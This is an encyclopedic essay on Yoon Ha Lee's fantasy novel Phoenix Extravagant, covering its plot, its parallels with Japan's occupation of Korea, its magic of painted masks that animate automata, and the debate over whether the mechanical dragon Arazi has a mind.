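# Yoon Ha Lee's Phoenix Extravagant and the sentient automaton dragon Arazi

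## The novel, its setting and how Lee came to write it

Solaris published *Phoenix Extravagant*, a fantasy novel by the Korean American writer Yoon Ha Lee, in October 2020. The story takes place in Hwaguk, an invented country that stands for Korea, a few years after its conquest by the empire of Razan, which stands for Japan. The Razanei police the streets with automata, machines that move and act because of symbols painted on their wooden masks. They force the main character, a painter, to paint such symbols. The machine they most want to control is Arazi, a dragon that they built for war but that refuses to kill.

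Lee was born in Houston in 1979, grew up in Texas and South Korea, and studied mathematics before turning to fiction full time. His best-known earlier work is *Machineries of Empire*, a far-future military trilogy whose first volume, *Ninefox Gambit*, won the Locus Award for best first novel. *Phoenix Extravagant* is a self-contained book on a smaller scale. Gautam Bhatia called it "an altogether softer novel" in a 2021 review for Strange Horizons. In a 2020 podcast interview, The Fantasy Inn's *Episode 54*, Lee pitched it as the story of a nonbinary artist and a "pacifist mecha-dragon" who join forces to fight an evil empire. Mecha are the giant robots of Japanese comics and animation.

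### Characters and plot

The painter, Gyen Jebi, is in their mid-twenties. Jebi is nonbinary, identifying as neither male nor female, and Lee uses "they" for them throughout. Martin Cahill observes in Reactor's *Art and Automata in Phoenix Extravagant by Yoon Ha Lee* (2020) that a few characters may not quite understand Jebi's gender, but none uses it to hurt or belittle them. The book's quarrels over identity concern nationality. Lee intended this, and in The Korea Herald's *‘Nine Fox Gambit’ author highlights history, gender in sci-fi fantasy romance* (2023) he describes nonbinary identity in the story as "just a part of the daily fabric of life".

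Jebi and their older sister, Bongsunga, are orphans, and Bongsunga more or less raised Jebi. Her wife, Jia, died in the war of conquest, and Bongsunga is secretly plotting rebellion. Jebi's friend Hak is a gumiho, the nine-tailed fox of Korean folklore, who makes a living selling Hwagugin art and antiquities to Razanei collectors. Girai Hafanden is deputy minister of the Ministry of Armor, the Razanei military department that makes and maintains the automata, and Dzuge Vei is the ministry's "duelist prime", a master swordswoman.

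The story opens with Jebi taking an examination for a job at the Ministry of Art, under a Razanei name they have acquired to improve their prospects. Bongsunga finds out about the name, calls it a betrayal of Jia's memory and throws Jebi out. Jebi takes refuge with Hak, then learns that they have failed the examination. Hafanden offers Jebi work at the Ministry of Armor and threatens to arrest Bongsunga if Jebi refuses.

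Jebi is confined to the Summer Palace and has to design a new mask for Arazi under Vei's supervision. The ministry blames Arazi for a massacre at Ppalgan-Namu. Jebi discovers that the ministry makes its magical pigments by destroying Hwagugin artworks, which it gets from Hak. Jebi also recognizes Vei as the duelist who killed Jia. The new mask lets Arazi talk to Jebi telepathically, and Arazi tells them that it refused the order to kill.

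Jebi resolves to free the dragon. They become Vei's lover, steal her keys and get caught. Vei, who has also been working against the Razanei, breaks into the cell to rescue Jebi. With a stolen pigment called Phoenix Extravagant, Jebi sets off an earthquake that destroys the palace, and all three escape, first to Vei's family and then to a rebel camp, where Jebi finds Bongsunga. During a rebel raid, Vei kills Hak. Hafanden's troops then shell the camp. Jebi stops their tanks with a second earthquake, Hafanden shoots Jebi, and Arazi kills Hafanden. Jebi recovers, and the three leave the rebels, taking Hwagugin artworks with them so that the ministry cannot make more pigment. From high in the air, Jebi sees a foreign fleet preparing for war on both Hwaguk and Razan.

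### The Korean model

Japan made Korea a protectorate in 1905, annexed it in August 1910 and ruled it until the surrender of 1945. The occupation in Lee's novel has been shorter. Publishers Weekly's *Phoenix Extravagant* (2020) and The Frumious Consortium's *Phoenix Extravagant by Yoon Ha Lee*, a blog review from 2023, both put the conquest of Hwaguk six years before the story begins. Cahill places it in Jebi's childhood, which is hard to reconcile with that figure because Jebi is in their mid-twenties. If the six-year figure is right, Jebi was nearly grown when the Razanei came and remembers the country as it was before.

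The empire of Razan renames Hwaguk "Administrative Territory Fourteen", which implies that there are thirteen earlier territories, and Razanei speakers have turned the number into a slur, "Fourteener". This is harsher than Japan's renaming of Korea, which it governed as Chōsen, the Japanese reading of Joseon, the name of the old Korean kingdom.

Japan's colonial policy on Korean names was more complicated than the usual summary, that Japan forced Koreans to take Japanese ones. In 1911 the colonial government forbade Koreans to use names that might pass for Japanese. It reversed itself only in 1939 and 1940, with a policy called *sōshi-kaimei* ("create a family name, change the given name"). Households had from 11 February to 10 August 1940 to register a family name of their own choosing. By April, 3.9 percent had done so; by the deadline, 80.3 percent had. Changing a given name was optional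 and required a fee, and only 9.6 percent of Koreans in Korea did it. Scholars disagree about why registrations rose so suddenly. Most see official pressure behind the rise, and people who held out could lose their jobs or school places. Others argue that many Koreans took Japanese names voluntarily, to escape discrimination.

Jebi's second name, Tesserao Tsennan, falls in the grey area of that dispute. Nobody orders them to take it. Cahill says they buy it because Hwagugin can hardly make a living under the occupation, and The Frumious Consortium adds that painters' commissions have dried up since the invasion. Lee gives Jebi the most voluntary version of the historical act, then has Bongsunga treat it as treason. Lee later raises the question of whether a choice made under that kind of pressure counts as a choice for Arazi as well.

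By the end of its rule over Korea, Japan had nearly banned the Korean language, and Bhatia lists language, names and art among the things Razan is trying to erase. Lee told The Fantasy Inn that he wanted to write about this side of colonialism because people so easily think of conquest in purely military terms.

His claims about art need more checking. In the same interview Lee said that the Japanese "actually did destroy Korean artworks" and that they relandscaped Korean gardens to interrupt their feng shui, the traditional belief (*pungsu* in Korean) about how buildings should fit the surrounding land. Much of this is accurate. Japanese forces carried off tens of thousands of cultural objects, and the colonial authorities pulled down hundreds of historic buildings in whole or in part. The most notorious case is Gyeongbok Palace in Seoul, which the founders of the Joseon dynasty built in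 1395 in a capital laid out on *pungsu* principles. According to South Korea's Cultural Heritage Administration, Japan destroyed 90 percent of the palace's buildings for an exhibition in 1915, and the colonial government later put its headquarters on the site. Another royal palace, Changgyeong, became a public park. The Korea Times (2020) describes a zoo with 361 animals, a botanical garden, a museum and thousands of planted cherry trees there.

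The relandscaping certainly happened, but the motive Lee gives for it, spoiling a garden's feng shui, is less certain. A zoo in a palace may well have served to humiliate the royal house, which is a different aim, and at Gyeongbok a Korean king's own modernizing projects had already damaged the old plan. For artworks, the evidence is firmest for removal and demolition. In the novel, Hak's trade with Razanei collectors parallels the removal. Lee invented the ministry's practice of grinding art down for pigment, though its force comes from the real losses.

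The West is the third party in both the history and the novel. Joseon had tried to keep foreigners out; the United States forced Japan open in 1854, and Japan did the same to Korea in 1876. Hwaguk used to bar Western traders and diplomats, and its conquerors now worry about Western power. In the chapter that Tor.com printed before publication, *Read an Excerpt From Yoon Ha Lee’s Phoenix Extravagant* (2020), Hafanden uses this threat to justify the conquest. He declines to use the word "Fourteener", grants that Jebi's people have a valuable identity of their own, and argues that Hwagugin and Razanei can resist Western arts and ideas only together: "The means may be regrettable, but the cause justifies it." Jebi, who has just heard him speak of "my people", shudders. The scene is a good portrait of an empire that believes it is acting in self-defence, and the fleet in the novel's last scene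 shows that Hafanden was at least right about the danger. Lee has turned down requests for a sequel because of the history that followed, telling The Korea Herald that after the occupation "the next thing up is the Korean War. And that is depressing."

### Family history and a discarded draft

Lee believed that his maternal grandfather had collaborated with the Japanese occupiers, but he stated this less firmly over time. In 2020 he told The Fantasy Inn that his grandfather "actually was a collaborator" who had gone to university in Japan, learned calligraphy from the Japanese and spoke the language fluently. In a 2023 interview with The Korea Herald, he said only that he suspected it. His grandfather had died some years before, and Lee had never had the chance to ask him what it was like or what compromises he had to make. Lee cited the Japanese degree and fluent Japanese both times, so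 the later version looks like a more careful statement of the same inference. The novel explores what Lee never got to ask about, as Jebi works for the occupier and the reader sees each compromise as they make it.

Lee first set the novel in what he calls a fake Renaissance Europe. He wrote 40,000 words, about half a novel by his own estimate, but after several months he decided that it was not working, threw the words out and started again in a setting he felt some connection to. The book database FictionDB still carries a blurb that may describe the original idea. In it, a symbol-painter runs out of the pigment Phoenix Extravagant and goes looking for its source. That painter is also a colonial subject, but there is no dragon, sister or Korea in the blurb. In Zeringue's interview *Yoon Ha Lee* (2020), Lee recalls that all his teenage stories had Western characters because it "literally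 hadn't occurred to me" to draw on his Korean heritage.

Lee took his characters' names from nature, such as Jebi ("swallow") and Bongsunga ("balsam"), so that they would not share names with well-known Koreans. He made up a naming language for the Razanei, also to avoid the names of real historical figures. He made Jebi a painter because he paints watercolours himself. Pottery is the more famous Korean art, but he knew nothing about it and had already lost months. He also has aphantasia, the inability to form mental pictures, and Wright's profile *Yoon Ha Lee* (2020), in the magazine SFX, names the puzzle of what other people see in the mind's eye as one of the book's starting points. To work around this, Lee kept a stack of books on Korean art and culture by his desk and looked at the pictures whenever he got stuck. His test readers caught other gaps, and he remembers one complaint that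 he had described the dragon in only two sentences.

Arazi's body comes from Japanese anime, while its temperament owes more to Korean dragons. Lee, who discovered anime in college, told Zeringue that series like *The Vision of Escaflowne* directly inspired Arazi, which he called "really ironic" in a novel about Japanese colonialism. He grew up on Western fantasies in which dragons breathe fire and destroy villages, and only later met the kinder dragons of Korean and other Asian myths. He told The Korea Herald that he thought a dragon "who is a friend" would be fun to write. The novel uses both kinds of dragon, since the ministry's story about Ppalgan-Namu presents Arazi as the kind that destroys villages.

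### Reception

Publishers Weekly's March 2020 review of the novel gave a June publication date, but Solaris later moved the release to October. Hubble, a South Korean science fiction imprint, published a Korean translation in January 2023.

Publishers Weekly, in what NetGalley's *Phoenix Extravagant* page identifies as a starred review, called the novel "an arresting tale of loyalty, identity, and the power of art" and said readers who knew Korean history would get the most out of its detail. Cahill considered it another triumph for Lee. Nearly every reviewer liked Arazi. Di Filippo (2020), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Phoenix Extravagant by Yoon Ha Lee* for Locus, named the dragon "the great scene-stealer" ahead of all the human characters. Reading the End's review, *Phoenix Extravagant, Yoon Ha Lee* (2020), was also full of affection for the dragon. Its one mild complaint about the novel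 was that Jebi and Vei go from a fling to devotion rather fast.

Some ordinary readers liked the novel less, mostly because of its prose. In *G. Deyke reviewed Phoenix Extravagant by Yoon Ha Lee*, Deyke gave it three stars and found the writing "dumbed-down, overexplained" and too fond of rhetorical questions compared with the *Machineries of Empire* books. Deyke had expected young adult fiction, which may have affected the verdict, and was unsure what to make of the ending, but adored the "fantasy robot dragon". *A review by thevampiremars* also gave the novel three stars, citing repetitive phrasing, too much telling rather than showing, and a protagonist too apathetic for the emotional scenes to work.

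## How painted masks animate and control the automata

An automaton in *Phoenix Extravagant* has a metal body and a painted wooden mask for a face, and the paint makes it move. Early readers on NetGalley disagreed about how fully Lee explains this magic. One thought he explained the masks, symbols and pigments in such detail that the fox spirits seemed out of place, while another found no detailed explanation of how some of the magic works. The main steps are clear, though, and begin with the Ministry of Armor destroying artworks.

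### From artwork to pigment

In the first step, as Publishers Weekly describes it, a classic Hwagugin artwork is reduced to a powder with magical properties. Ordinary paint also starts as coloured powder, so the process resembles real paint-making, except that the raw material is a finished artwork.

The word "classic" matters because it may mean that the supply of art for making pigment is limited. One reader on NetGalley describes the sources as works by dead Hwagugin artists, and another calls them priceless originals. If only old works can be used, the supply is fixed and each pot of pigment reduces it, whereas the ministry could have its painters make new works to grind if any painting would do.

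The process seems to work on the conquerors' art too. A third NetGalley reader mentions Bongsunga's willingness to "render" Razanei art, presumably into pigment. If so, the magic does not require Hwagugin art, and the ministry grinds that art up because it is willing to lose it.

Accounts differ on how much Jebi takes part in destroying the artworks. Publishers Weekly describes it as part of Jebi's job, while in other summaries Jebi discovers that the ministry does it. Both could be true if the practice was well under way when Jebi arrived, but the first version makes Jebi much more complicit.

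The ministry has several of these pigments. Phoenix Extravagant is among the rarest and most powerful.

### The mask and its symbols

Vei tells Jebi that the paints give automata "the illusion of life" and whatever qualities the ministry wants, such as loyalty or courage. Gautam Bhatia, who quotes the passage in Strange Horizons, says instead that the choice of patterns determines an automaton's character and actions. Vei later orders Jebi to use both the pigments and the existing symbols to "write a new grammar for the dragon", so that it can fight without going berserk.

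Most likely, the pigment supplies the power and the symbols direct it. Loyalty is of little use to an army unless its object is specified, and courage can lead a soldier to hold a wall or to desert. A grammar gives these qualities direction by combining symbols into instructions. One NetGalley reader calls this a magical sentence structure, and another was reminded of computer code. Publishers Weekly likewise writes of painting "codes" that program the machines.

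In the Tor.com excerpt, Jebi, a newcomer, walks through the ministry's underground complex past guard posts, each with two humans and two automata. Jebi decides to keep track of the patterns on the automata's masks but cannot remember any of them. Farther on, they reach metal doors etched with snaking symbols filled with bruise-coloured enamel, and trying to memorize the shapes makes their head ache. Fear may be enough to explain why Jebi cannot remember the masks. But Jebi is also a trained painter, and Lee may be hinting that the ministry's writing is hard to copy by design.

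Before seeing Arazi, Jebi has seen only automata in human form. They reason that the makers can choose any shape, just as a sculptor can carve a bear or a badger from the same piece of jade. Because the body matters less than the mask, the ministry can correct a faulty automaton by commissioning a new mask and keeping the expensive metal. But the ministry does not completely trust the paint, and it keeps Arazi chained inside a circle of green paint on the cavern floor while the dragon waits for its new mask.

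A painter who knows the grammar can also read someone else's mask. Jebi studies Arazi's existing glyphs and finds that they rule out violence, which is the first solid reason to doubt the ministry's story about Ppalgan-Namu.

### A contradiction gives a choice

The most important rule of the grammar is that "If there's a contradiction, it gets a choice" (p. 95, quoted by Bhatia). A character illustrates it with glyphs in which an instruction to "defend the base" clashes with another to "defer to authority". The ministry's painters therefore try to leave paradoxes out, "so we can completely predict the automaton's actions".

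The two instructions conflict only in certain situations, so a sentry could follow both for years. Suppose, in an example that is not from the novel, that an automaton is guarding a base when enemy troops attack. If the officer in charge orders it to hold the gate, it defends the base by obeying. If the officer orders a retreat, it has to stay to defend the base and leave to defer to authority. It cannot do both, so under the rule it gets a choice.

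A painter could prevent this by ranking the instructions, so that the higher-ranked one takes precedence when two conflict. The passage mentions only keeping paradoxes out, but ranking is one obvious way to do that.

| Situation during the attack | "Defend the base" requires | "Defer to authority" requires | What the automaton does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer orders it to hold the gate | Stay | Stay | Stays |
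| Officer orders a retreat, no ranking | Stay | Leave | Chooses for itself |
| Officer orders a retreat, authority ranked first | Stay | Leave | Leaves |
| Officer orders a retreat, defence ranked first | Stay | Leave | Stays |

Either ranking makes the automaton predictable again, but either can go badly. If authority ranks first, an enemy who captures or impersonates an officer can order the automaton to abandon the base. If defence ranks first, the officers cannot pull the automaton out of a hopeless position. Ranking also means that the painter, rather than the automaton, decides which matters more, and has to do so before knowing what the battle will look like.

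Ranking also has limits. If two officers of equal rank shout opposite orders, the instruction to defer to authority conflicts with itself, and ranking it above or below other instructions doesn't settle which officer to obey. Masks with more instructions are also harder to check. Ten instructions make 45 pairs that might conflict, compared with one pair for two instructions. Some of those pairs may conflict only in circumstances that nobody at the ministry has imagined, so the painters can probably only do their best to prevent conflicts.

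The quoted lines fit two readings of how much choice the automaton gets when its instructions conflict. On the narrow reading, it may pick which of the two instructions to obey, so the sentry either stays or leaves. On the wider one, the conflict cancels both instructions and the sentry may do anything, including surrender. The wider reading resembles the rule in classical logic that any statement follows from a contradiction. Lee, a mathematician by training, would know this rule. Even the narrow reading is enough to make the ministry's predictions unreliable.

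Bhatia describes the ministry's project as giving automata intelligence while removing their ability to choose. Jebi immediately sees the similarity to how their own people have been treated, and thinks of "the choices that had been taken away from them". The ministry recruited Jebi in much the same way, by threatening Bongsunga until Jebi had only one option.

### Asimov's robots and the golem

Bhatia suggests that the contradiction may remind readers of Isaac Asimov's 1941 story "Liar!". Asimov's robots obey a First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Herbie, the robot in the story, can read minds, so it knows what would hurt people's feelings. It counts this as harm and tells everyone what they want to hear. One of these lies humiliates Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist. In revenge, she presses Herbie on a question until its mind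 collapses, because both answering and staying silent would hurt the people who asked.

An impossible demand breaks Asimov's robot but frees Lee's automaton. The second outcome is worse for the ministry, because a machine that seizes up only needs repair, but the ministry can't predict what an automaton will do if it starts making its own decisions in the middle of a battle.

The parallel is closer to the case of the two officers than to the example on page 95. Asimov ranked his laws, with the safety of humans above obedience, so a robot ordered to hurt someone knows which law to follow. Ranking doesn't help Herbie, because he breaks the same law whether he speaks or keeps silent. Lying also comes up in the novel, when Jebi worries while designing Arazi's mask that a dragon with a choice might lie to them.

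The Frumious Consortium's review describes the automata as robots willing to hurt people or to stand by while people get hurt, the opposite of what Asimov's First Law requires. The glyph grammar has no built-in protection for people, so a painter has to write it into the mask, as somebody evidently did for Arazi.

Di Filippo notes that Robert Jackson Bennett's fantasy novel *Foundryside* also uses symbols to give lifeless matter agency, and wonders whether the idea goes back to the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, with its "shem-incised forehead". A shem is a name of God. In some versions of the legend, the maker writes it on a slip of paper and puts it in the golem's mouth. In others, the maker writes *emet* ("truth") on the forehead and later stops the golem by rubbing out the first letter, which leaves *met* ("dead").

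The automata resemble golems in that a maker brings a body to life by writing on its face. But the golem's word mostly just turns it on or off, while a mask carries many instructions that a painter can revise without putting an end to the automaton. The comparison fits the ministry's account of Arazi better than it fits the dragon itself. In the best-known golem stories, the servant runs wild and its maker has to stop it, which is roughly what the ministry says happened at Ppalgan-Namu. Di Filippo also refers to the dragon's "fatal malfunctions", though Jebi's reading of the glyphs suggests otherwise.

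### What the paint costs

Lee got the idea that magical paint could run out from a golden pigment in his own paintbox, PO49, which painters know as Quinacridone Gold. In *You’re My Inspiration with Yoon Ha Lee*, he explains that manufacturers first made it for car paint. When the colour went out of fashion, the art supplier Daniel Smith bought up the world's stock and used it in watercolours until it was gone. The company now mixes a substitute from two other pigments, but Lee can see the difference and keeps a small stockpile of the original. In his interview with The Fantasy Inn, he guessed that a pan of it might cost 200 dollars on eBay, if one could be found.

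As a child with Crayola markers, Lee never imagined that a colour could run out. Colour is unlimited on a computer, but real paint can be used up. This made him wonder about a world in which certain pigments had magical properties and then ran out. The golden glow of the pigment PO49 also gave him the phoenix in the title, as he told Zeringue in *Yoon Ha Lee*.

PO49 disappeared because car buyers lost interest in it, and only watercolourists were worse off. Lee's fictional pigments are scarce because they are made by destroying art that Hwaguk cannot replace. He describes his magic system as good for "dastardly enchantments, with a side of genocide", and reports that his teenage daughter asked in exasperation whether he was writing about genocide *again*. He means cultural genocide, the destruction of what makes a people a people. Each automaton uses up some of Hwaguk's art and is then sent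 to police Hwagugin streets, so the conquered people's own art helps enforce their occupation.

In the Tor.com excerpt, Hafanden courteously tells Jebi that Hwagugin identity is valuable, but his ministry values it as raw material.

Martin Cahill writes in Reactor that much of Jebi's pain comes from seeing art, and the identity it carries, "lost in service to war". He also stresses that Jebi has no special powers and that the magical paints are only tools. He is right about the powers, which is why the ministry can simply conscript a painter. But the paints are more than tools, because each of them used to be a work of art.

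Jebi's resistance still depends on the magical pigments. They use pigment to make an invisibility charm, but Hafanden catches them. They set off an earthquake at the Summer Palace by writing in the dirt with Phoenix Extravagant, and use up the rest on a second earthquake that stops Hafanden's tanks. The novel's editor, David Thomas Moore, accurately promised "(literally) earthshaking magic" in Rebellion Publishing's *New original fantasy by Yoon Ha Lee, Phoenix Extravagant* (2020). Neither earthquake requires a mask or a machine, so the ministry's automata are only one use of a more general power.

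Jebi has a good defence for using the powder, since the artworks were already past saving and using it saved lives. But the same defence would justify using the next jar, and eventually somebody would have to destroy more art to make more pigment. Bongsunga's readiness to render Razanei art into pigment shows how easily a rebel could take up the practice. The NetGalley reader who mentions it praises Lee for not treating her as the equal of Hafanden. It is fair to distinguish a desperate rebel from the official who started the practice, but the art would be just as lost. Vei seems to see the danger, because she agrees to help the rebels only if they destroy their remaining pigments, though enough Phoenix Extravagant survives for the second earthquake.

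Lee returned to this kind of empire in *Code and Codex*, a space opera released in the United States on 27 October 2026. Its empire, the Censorate, forbids every language but its own. According to Simon & Schuster's page for the book, the heroine's job is to extract useful information from foreign texts and then destroy them, along with entire languages. Her ruler can force anyone who understands her to obey. A reviewer on the blog an duilleag gheal considers the book the culmination of much of Lee's earlier work, including parts of *Phoenix Extravagant*. While an automaton gets a choice when its instructions conflict, a prisoner of the Censorate has made himself immune to the ruler's commands by giving himself a form of aphasia, a loss of language, so that he cannot understand them.

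## Arazi's mind and the case for its personhood

The Tor.com excerpt ends with Jebi's first meeting with Arazi. The dragon is pacing in a circle in a vast man-made cavern, under a wavering light with no visible source. It stands three times Jebi's height at the withers and has a wedge-shaped head inside a frill of wire coils and spikes. It reminds Jebi of a suit of armour that has grown beyond taming. Phoenix-coloured light burns behind the eyeholes of its mask, and its chains ring on the rock as it moves. Ministry staff stand around the edges of the cavern, perhaps only to watch.

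They treat Arazi as dangerous equipment, but Hafanden is less consistent. On the way down he mentions things to discuss "before we meet Vei and Arazi", as if the dragon were another colleague. Jebi translates the name as "storm", which is unlucky by Hwagugin standards, and decides it fits after seeing the dragon. When Hafanden then says the name aloud, the dragon stops with one forelimb raised as if to strike.

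None of this shows whether Arazi has a mind. Caged animals pace and dogs respond to their names, but a machine could also pace as part of a routine and respond to a command word. Arazi cannot speak yet, so Jebi can judge only by its movements.

### A witness who can lie

Jebi doubts the ministry's story about Ppalgan-Namu, and the dragon is the obvious witness. According to Andreas, a Goodreads reviewer, the pigments involved include Phoenix Extravagant, which supplies destructive power, and Blood Circle, which supplies loyalty to the empire. Jebi adds Talkative Cicada, a very common pigment that lets the dragon talk.

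Jebi's harder decision is how honest to make Arazi. In a passage on page 130 that Bhatia quotes, Jebi keeps hesitating. If the mask forces Arazi always to tell the truth, the dragon will tell anyone who asks that Jebi has been questioning it. If the mask gives Arazi a choice by containing a contradiction, the dragon might lie to Jebi.

Suppose Arazi says that it refused to kill the villagers. This would be conclusive if Arazi could not lie and Jebi had painted the mask correctly. But a guilty dragon that can lie would probably say the same, so Jebi has good reason to believe Arazi only because the glyphs on the old mask support its statement.

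A dragon that cannot lie is the better witness, but it is too dangerous to use because Hafanden could question it as easily as Jebi could. He is already threatening Bongsunga's safety to pressure Jebi. Jebi needs a witness who will tell them the truth but keep it from the ministry. Such a witness must be able to withhold answers, and that ability would also let it deceive Jebi.

Jebi could try a more elaborate mask that orders Arazi to tell Jebi the truth and say nothing to anyone else. But Hafanden might ask the dragon whether Jebi had been questioning it, and he could infer a lot from a sudden silence. Jebi would have to foresee every such trick and write a rule for it, while a dragon with a choice could deal with the tricks as they came. The mask would also make Arazi Jebi's instrument instead of the ministry's.

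### Altering a mind that cannot answer

Jebi alters Arazi's mind, or at least its means of expressing it, before Arazi can consent. Jebi could not have asked first, because nobody could hold a proper conversation with the dragon until it had a voice. Doctors operate on unconscious patients when delay would do harm and the patient would probably agree, and Jebi could claim that both conditions applied. The ministry was going to replace the mask anyway to make the dragon fight, and Jebi used the opportunity to add the ability to communicate.

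But if Arazi already had wishes, then Jebi rewrote its mind based on a guess about what it would want. Di Filippo attributes the decision to "curiosity and wonder", which would be poor reasons for altering someone's mind. Jebi could perhaps have tried a cruder way of asking, since Arazi stopped when it heard its name and might also have raised a claw for yes, though the staff in the cavern would have seen it. Arazi's later pleasure in talking cannot count as consent either, because a painter who can write loyalty into a mask can presumably write gratitude into it too.

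Jebi's defence is still the stronger case, but it applies only to the change that lets Arazi answer, because once Arazi can speak, anyone who wants to alter it again can ask first.

In Lee's short story "Beyond the Dragon's Gate" (2020), a military has altered the AIs that run its battleships to "improve" them, and the ships are destroying themselves. Soh Kam Yung, in *On living from the point of view of AIs*, links the cause to the AIs' sense of self and to what it means for them to have a ship as a body. According to Writing Atlas' *Beyond the Dragon's Gate*, the AIs have also taken names of their own, and the military's leader has a disgraced scientist kidnapped to talk to one of them.

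### Taffy, drunkenness and the colour of grass

The new mask lets Arazi and Jebi speak by telepathy, and Lee prints their telepathic speech in curly brackets. The link works at a distance, so Jebi can walk through the city describing bare sycamores, slush and quarrelling magpies to a dragon still chained underground. Arazi loves these descriptions. In lines quoted in Tom Bookbeard's 2021 review for the blog FanFiAddict, it is thrilled at the prospect of seeing somebody drunk, and it says "I want taffy", adding that Jebi can tell the dragon all about it.

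Arazi seems to want a sweet described to it as much as it wants the sweet itself. A NetGalley reader notices that it keeps asking about sensations it cannot have, and compares it to a sheltered but mature child. This curiosity is some of the best evidence that Arazi has wishes of its own, since a ministry building a weapon had no reason to give it an interest in sweets. But the curiosity could have come from Jebi's mask, as Jebi is an observant painter and may have passed that trait on to the dragon.

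Arazi also has firm ideas about what it is. Another Goodreads reviewer, laurel, quotes an exchange in which Arazi is asked whether it has ever tried flying. It replies, "I'm a dragon. I can fly," and turns out to be right. laurel sees Arazi as an imitation that became a real dragon by believing it was one, while Deyke thinks it matters more that Arazi is a robot than that it is a dragon. The flight doesn't settle this, because it may show only that the ministry built a body that could fly. But Arazi does infer what it can do from what it believes it is, which requires some idea of a self.

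The oddest exchange is on page 190, where Jebi asks, "When I see something grass-green, do you see sea-blue instead?" Arazi answers, "How would I know the difference?"

Philosophers call this puzzle the inverted spectrum, and John Locke described a version of it in 1690. Two people look at the same lawn, but one has the color experience that the other has when looking at the sea. Both learned the word "green" from adults who pointed at things like grass, so both call the lawn green. They sort paints into the same piles and stop at the same traffic lights. If the swap is thorough enough, nothing either of them says or does will reveal it.

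Some philosophers conclude that there is more to experience than behaviour can show. Others reply that a difference nobody could ever detect is no difference, or that a real swap of colours would be detectable. Strong yellow is much lighter than strong blue, for instance, so somebody who had those two reversed should find lemons dark. A swap of Jebi's pair of colours would be harder to detect. Korean has an adjective, *pureuda*, that covers both the green of grass and the blue of the sea, though Lee may not have had it in mind.

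Jebi has to describe the street to Arazi, which suggests that their telepathic link carries something closer to words than to experiences. If so, Arazi can't use it to compare Jebi's green with its own. The exchange also suits Lee, who has aphantasia and wonders what other people see in the mind's eye.

Arazi's reply shows intelligence, because it grasps at once why the question has no easy answer and recognizes a limit to its own knowledge. The reply doesn't show that Arazi experiences any colour, since a machine that felt nothing could give the same correct reply. But Jebi could not have answered the question either. People usually assume that anyone with a body and brain like theirs has experiences, but that reasoning doesn't support the same conclusion about Arazi, whose body is metal.

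One NetGalley reader asks whether a magical mechanical dragon could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's written answers from a human's. Arazi might well fail, since Di Filippo finds its conversation "off-kilter in a convincingly nonhuman way" and Reading the End describes it as very clever, but in a different way from a human. Failing would count against its ability to imitate people, which is separate from whether it has a mind.

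### When the mind begins

Several reviewers credit Jebi with creating Arazi's mind. Bookbeard writes that the dragon "gains sentience from Jebi's painting", and Di Filippo writes that Jebi "endows Arazi with telepathic sentience". David W, in a second FanFiAddict review, describes a mechanical object brought to life by paint, which is true of every automaton in the novel.

The plot suggests that Arazi had a mind before it met Jebi. It had already refused the order to kill at Ppalgan-Namu, when it was wearing its old mask. Once it can speak, it tells Jebi about the refusal as something it did and remembers.

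Arazi's refusal to kill is not conclusive evidence of personhood, because the old glyphs on its mask ruled out violence, and a dragon that cannot kill may not have refused to. But if the mask also required loyalty to the empire, an order to massacre villagers would have made the two instructions conflict, and by the rules of the glyph grammar Arazi would have had a choice. The mask probably did require loyalty, since the ministry would hardly have built a war machine without making it loyal.

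The simpler explanation is that Arazi could think all along and Jebi gave it a way to say so, although a sceptic could still argue that the new mask created a new mind, which mistook the old one's memories for its own. The reviewers' mistake is easy to make because readers, like Jebi, can't get to know the dragon until it talks.

### The automata that cannot speak

If Arazi had a mind before it had a voice, the other automata's silence is weak evidence that they lack minds. A Goodreads reviewer named Mike describes them as mindless, mute golems that carry out their instructions perfectly. Bookbeard thinks they have wishes of their own but lack the freedom to act on them. His best evidence is Arazi's plea on page 173, "Don't give us the means to think and then take away our choices," in which the dragon uses the plural as if it belongs to a group.

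Arazi could be wrong about the other automata. It may be assuming that they resemble it, when the ministry may have given its most ambitious machine a far richer mask than a street patrol needs. But the same kinds of pigment and the same grammar animate them all, so anyone who grants Arazi a mind needs a reason to deny one to the patrol automata.

Lee leaves this open, which annoys some readers. A NetGalley reader calls it the "Angel Problem", in which heroes who have been destroying supposedly mindless enemies learn that the enemies might have souls. The reader says the issue comes up about a third of the way through and is still unresolved when the battles start. thevampiremars complains that Arazi's own questions about the soul and the self are also left unresolved. Cathy, on Goodreads, noticed that Jebi almost frees other automata once or twice, and wished Jebi had done it.

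The loose end affects how readers judge Jebi's pacifism. Automata guard the ministry's complex, and the earthquake that brings down the Summer Palace presumably destroys some of them. If they have wishes, they are conscripts, and Jebi has killed them. Giving each one a voice would have been kinder, but it would have taken more pigment and so used up more art. Bookbeard found this conflict between the automata's minds and the artworks that go into them much more interesting than the rebellion that takes over the second half.

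### A colony of one

Bhatia reads the relationship between Jebi and Arazi as "a microcosm of the colonial relationship". The dilemma on page 130 supports him. Jebi has power over Arazi and is deciding how much freedom it can safely have, worried mainly about what it might do with that freedom. Hafanden think about Hwagugin in much the same way. Jebi also controls what Arazi learns of the outside world, since for a while it learns everything through them.

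The comparison works less well after that page. Jebi is a prisoner too, gives Arazi a choice despite the danger, and then risks their life to get it out. Colonizers usually take something from the people they rule, but Jebi gets little from Arazi except company and the truth about a massacre. The ministry fits the role of colonizer much better. It made Arazi out of Hwaguk's destroyed art, gave it a Razanei name and expected it to serve, which is close to what the occupation has done to Jebi. Cahill sees Arazi, Jebi and Vei as becoming "a family of sorts", each trying to live free in a world that tells them who to be.

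### Servitors and deuces

Lee had already written about machine minds in *Machineries of Empire*, whose servitors are mobile, intelligent robots that most humans barely notice. T. W. O'Brien, quoted in *Five books that explore the secret lives of robots* (Zeringue, 2018), says that Captain Kel Cheris seems to be the only human who regards them as people. She mourns them as she mourns her soldiers, and before a battle she asks them to take on an unfamiliar role, though she could order them to. The servitors debate how far to help her, because their safety depends on humans taking them for "well-trained furniture". Their loyalty later saves her life, after an enemy makes that mistake.

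In the last book, *Revenant Gun*, Lee tells part of the story from the viewpoint of a servitor called Hemiola. The reviewer for Robotics Through Science Fiction is unimpressed, arguing that a human servant could have filled the part, but notes that people keep forgetting the servitors are intelligent, even after the robots have helped to bring down the empire. The reviewer calls this an insight "into people, not robots".

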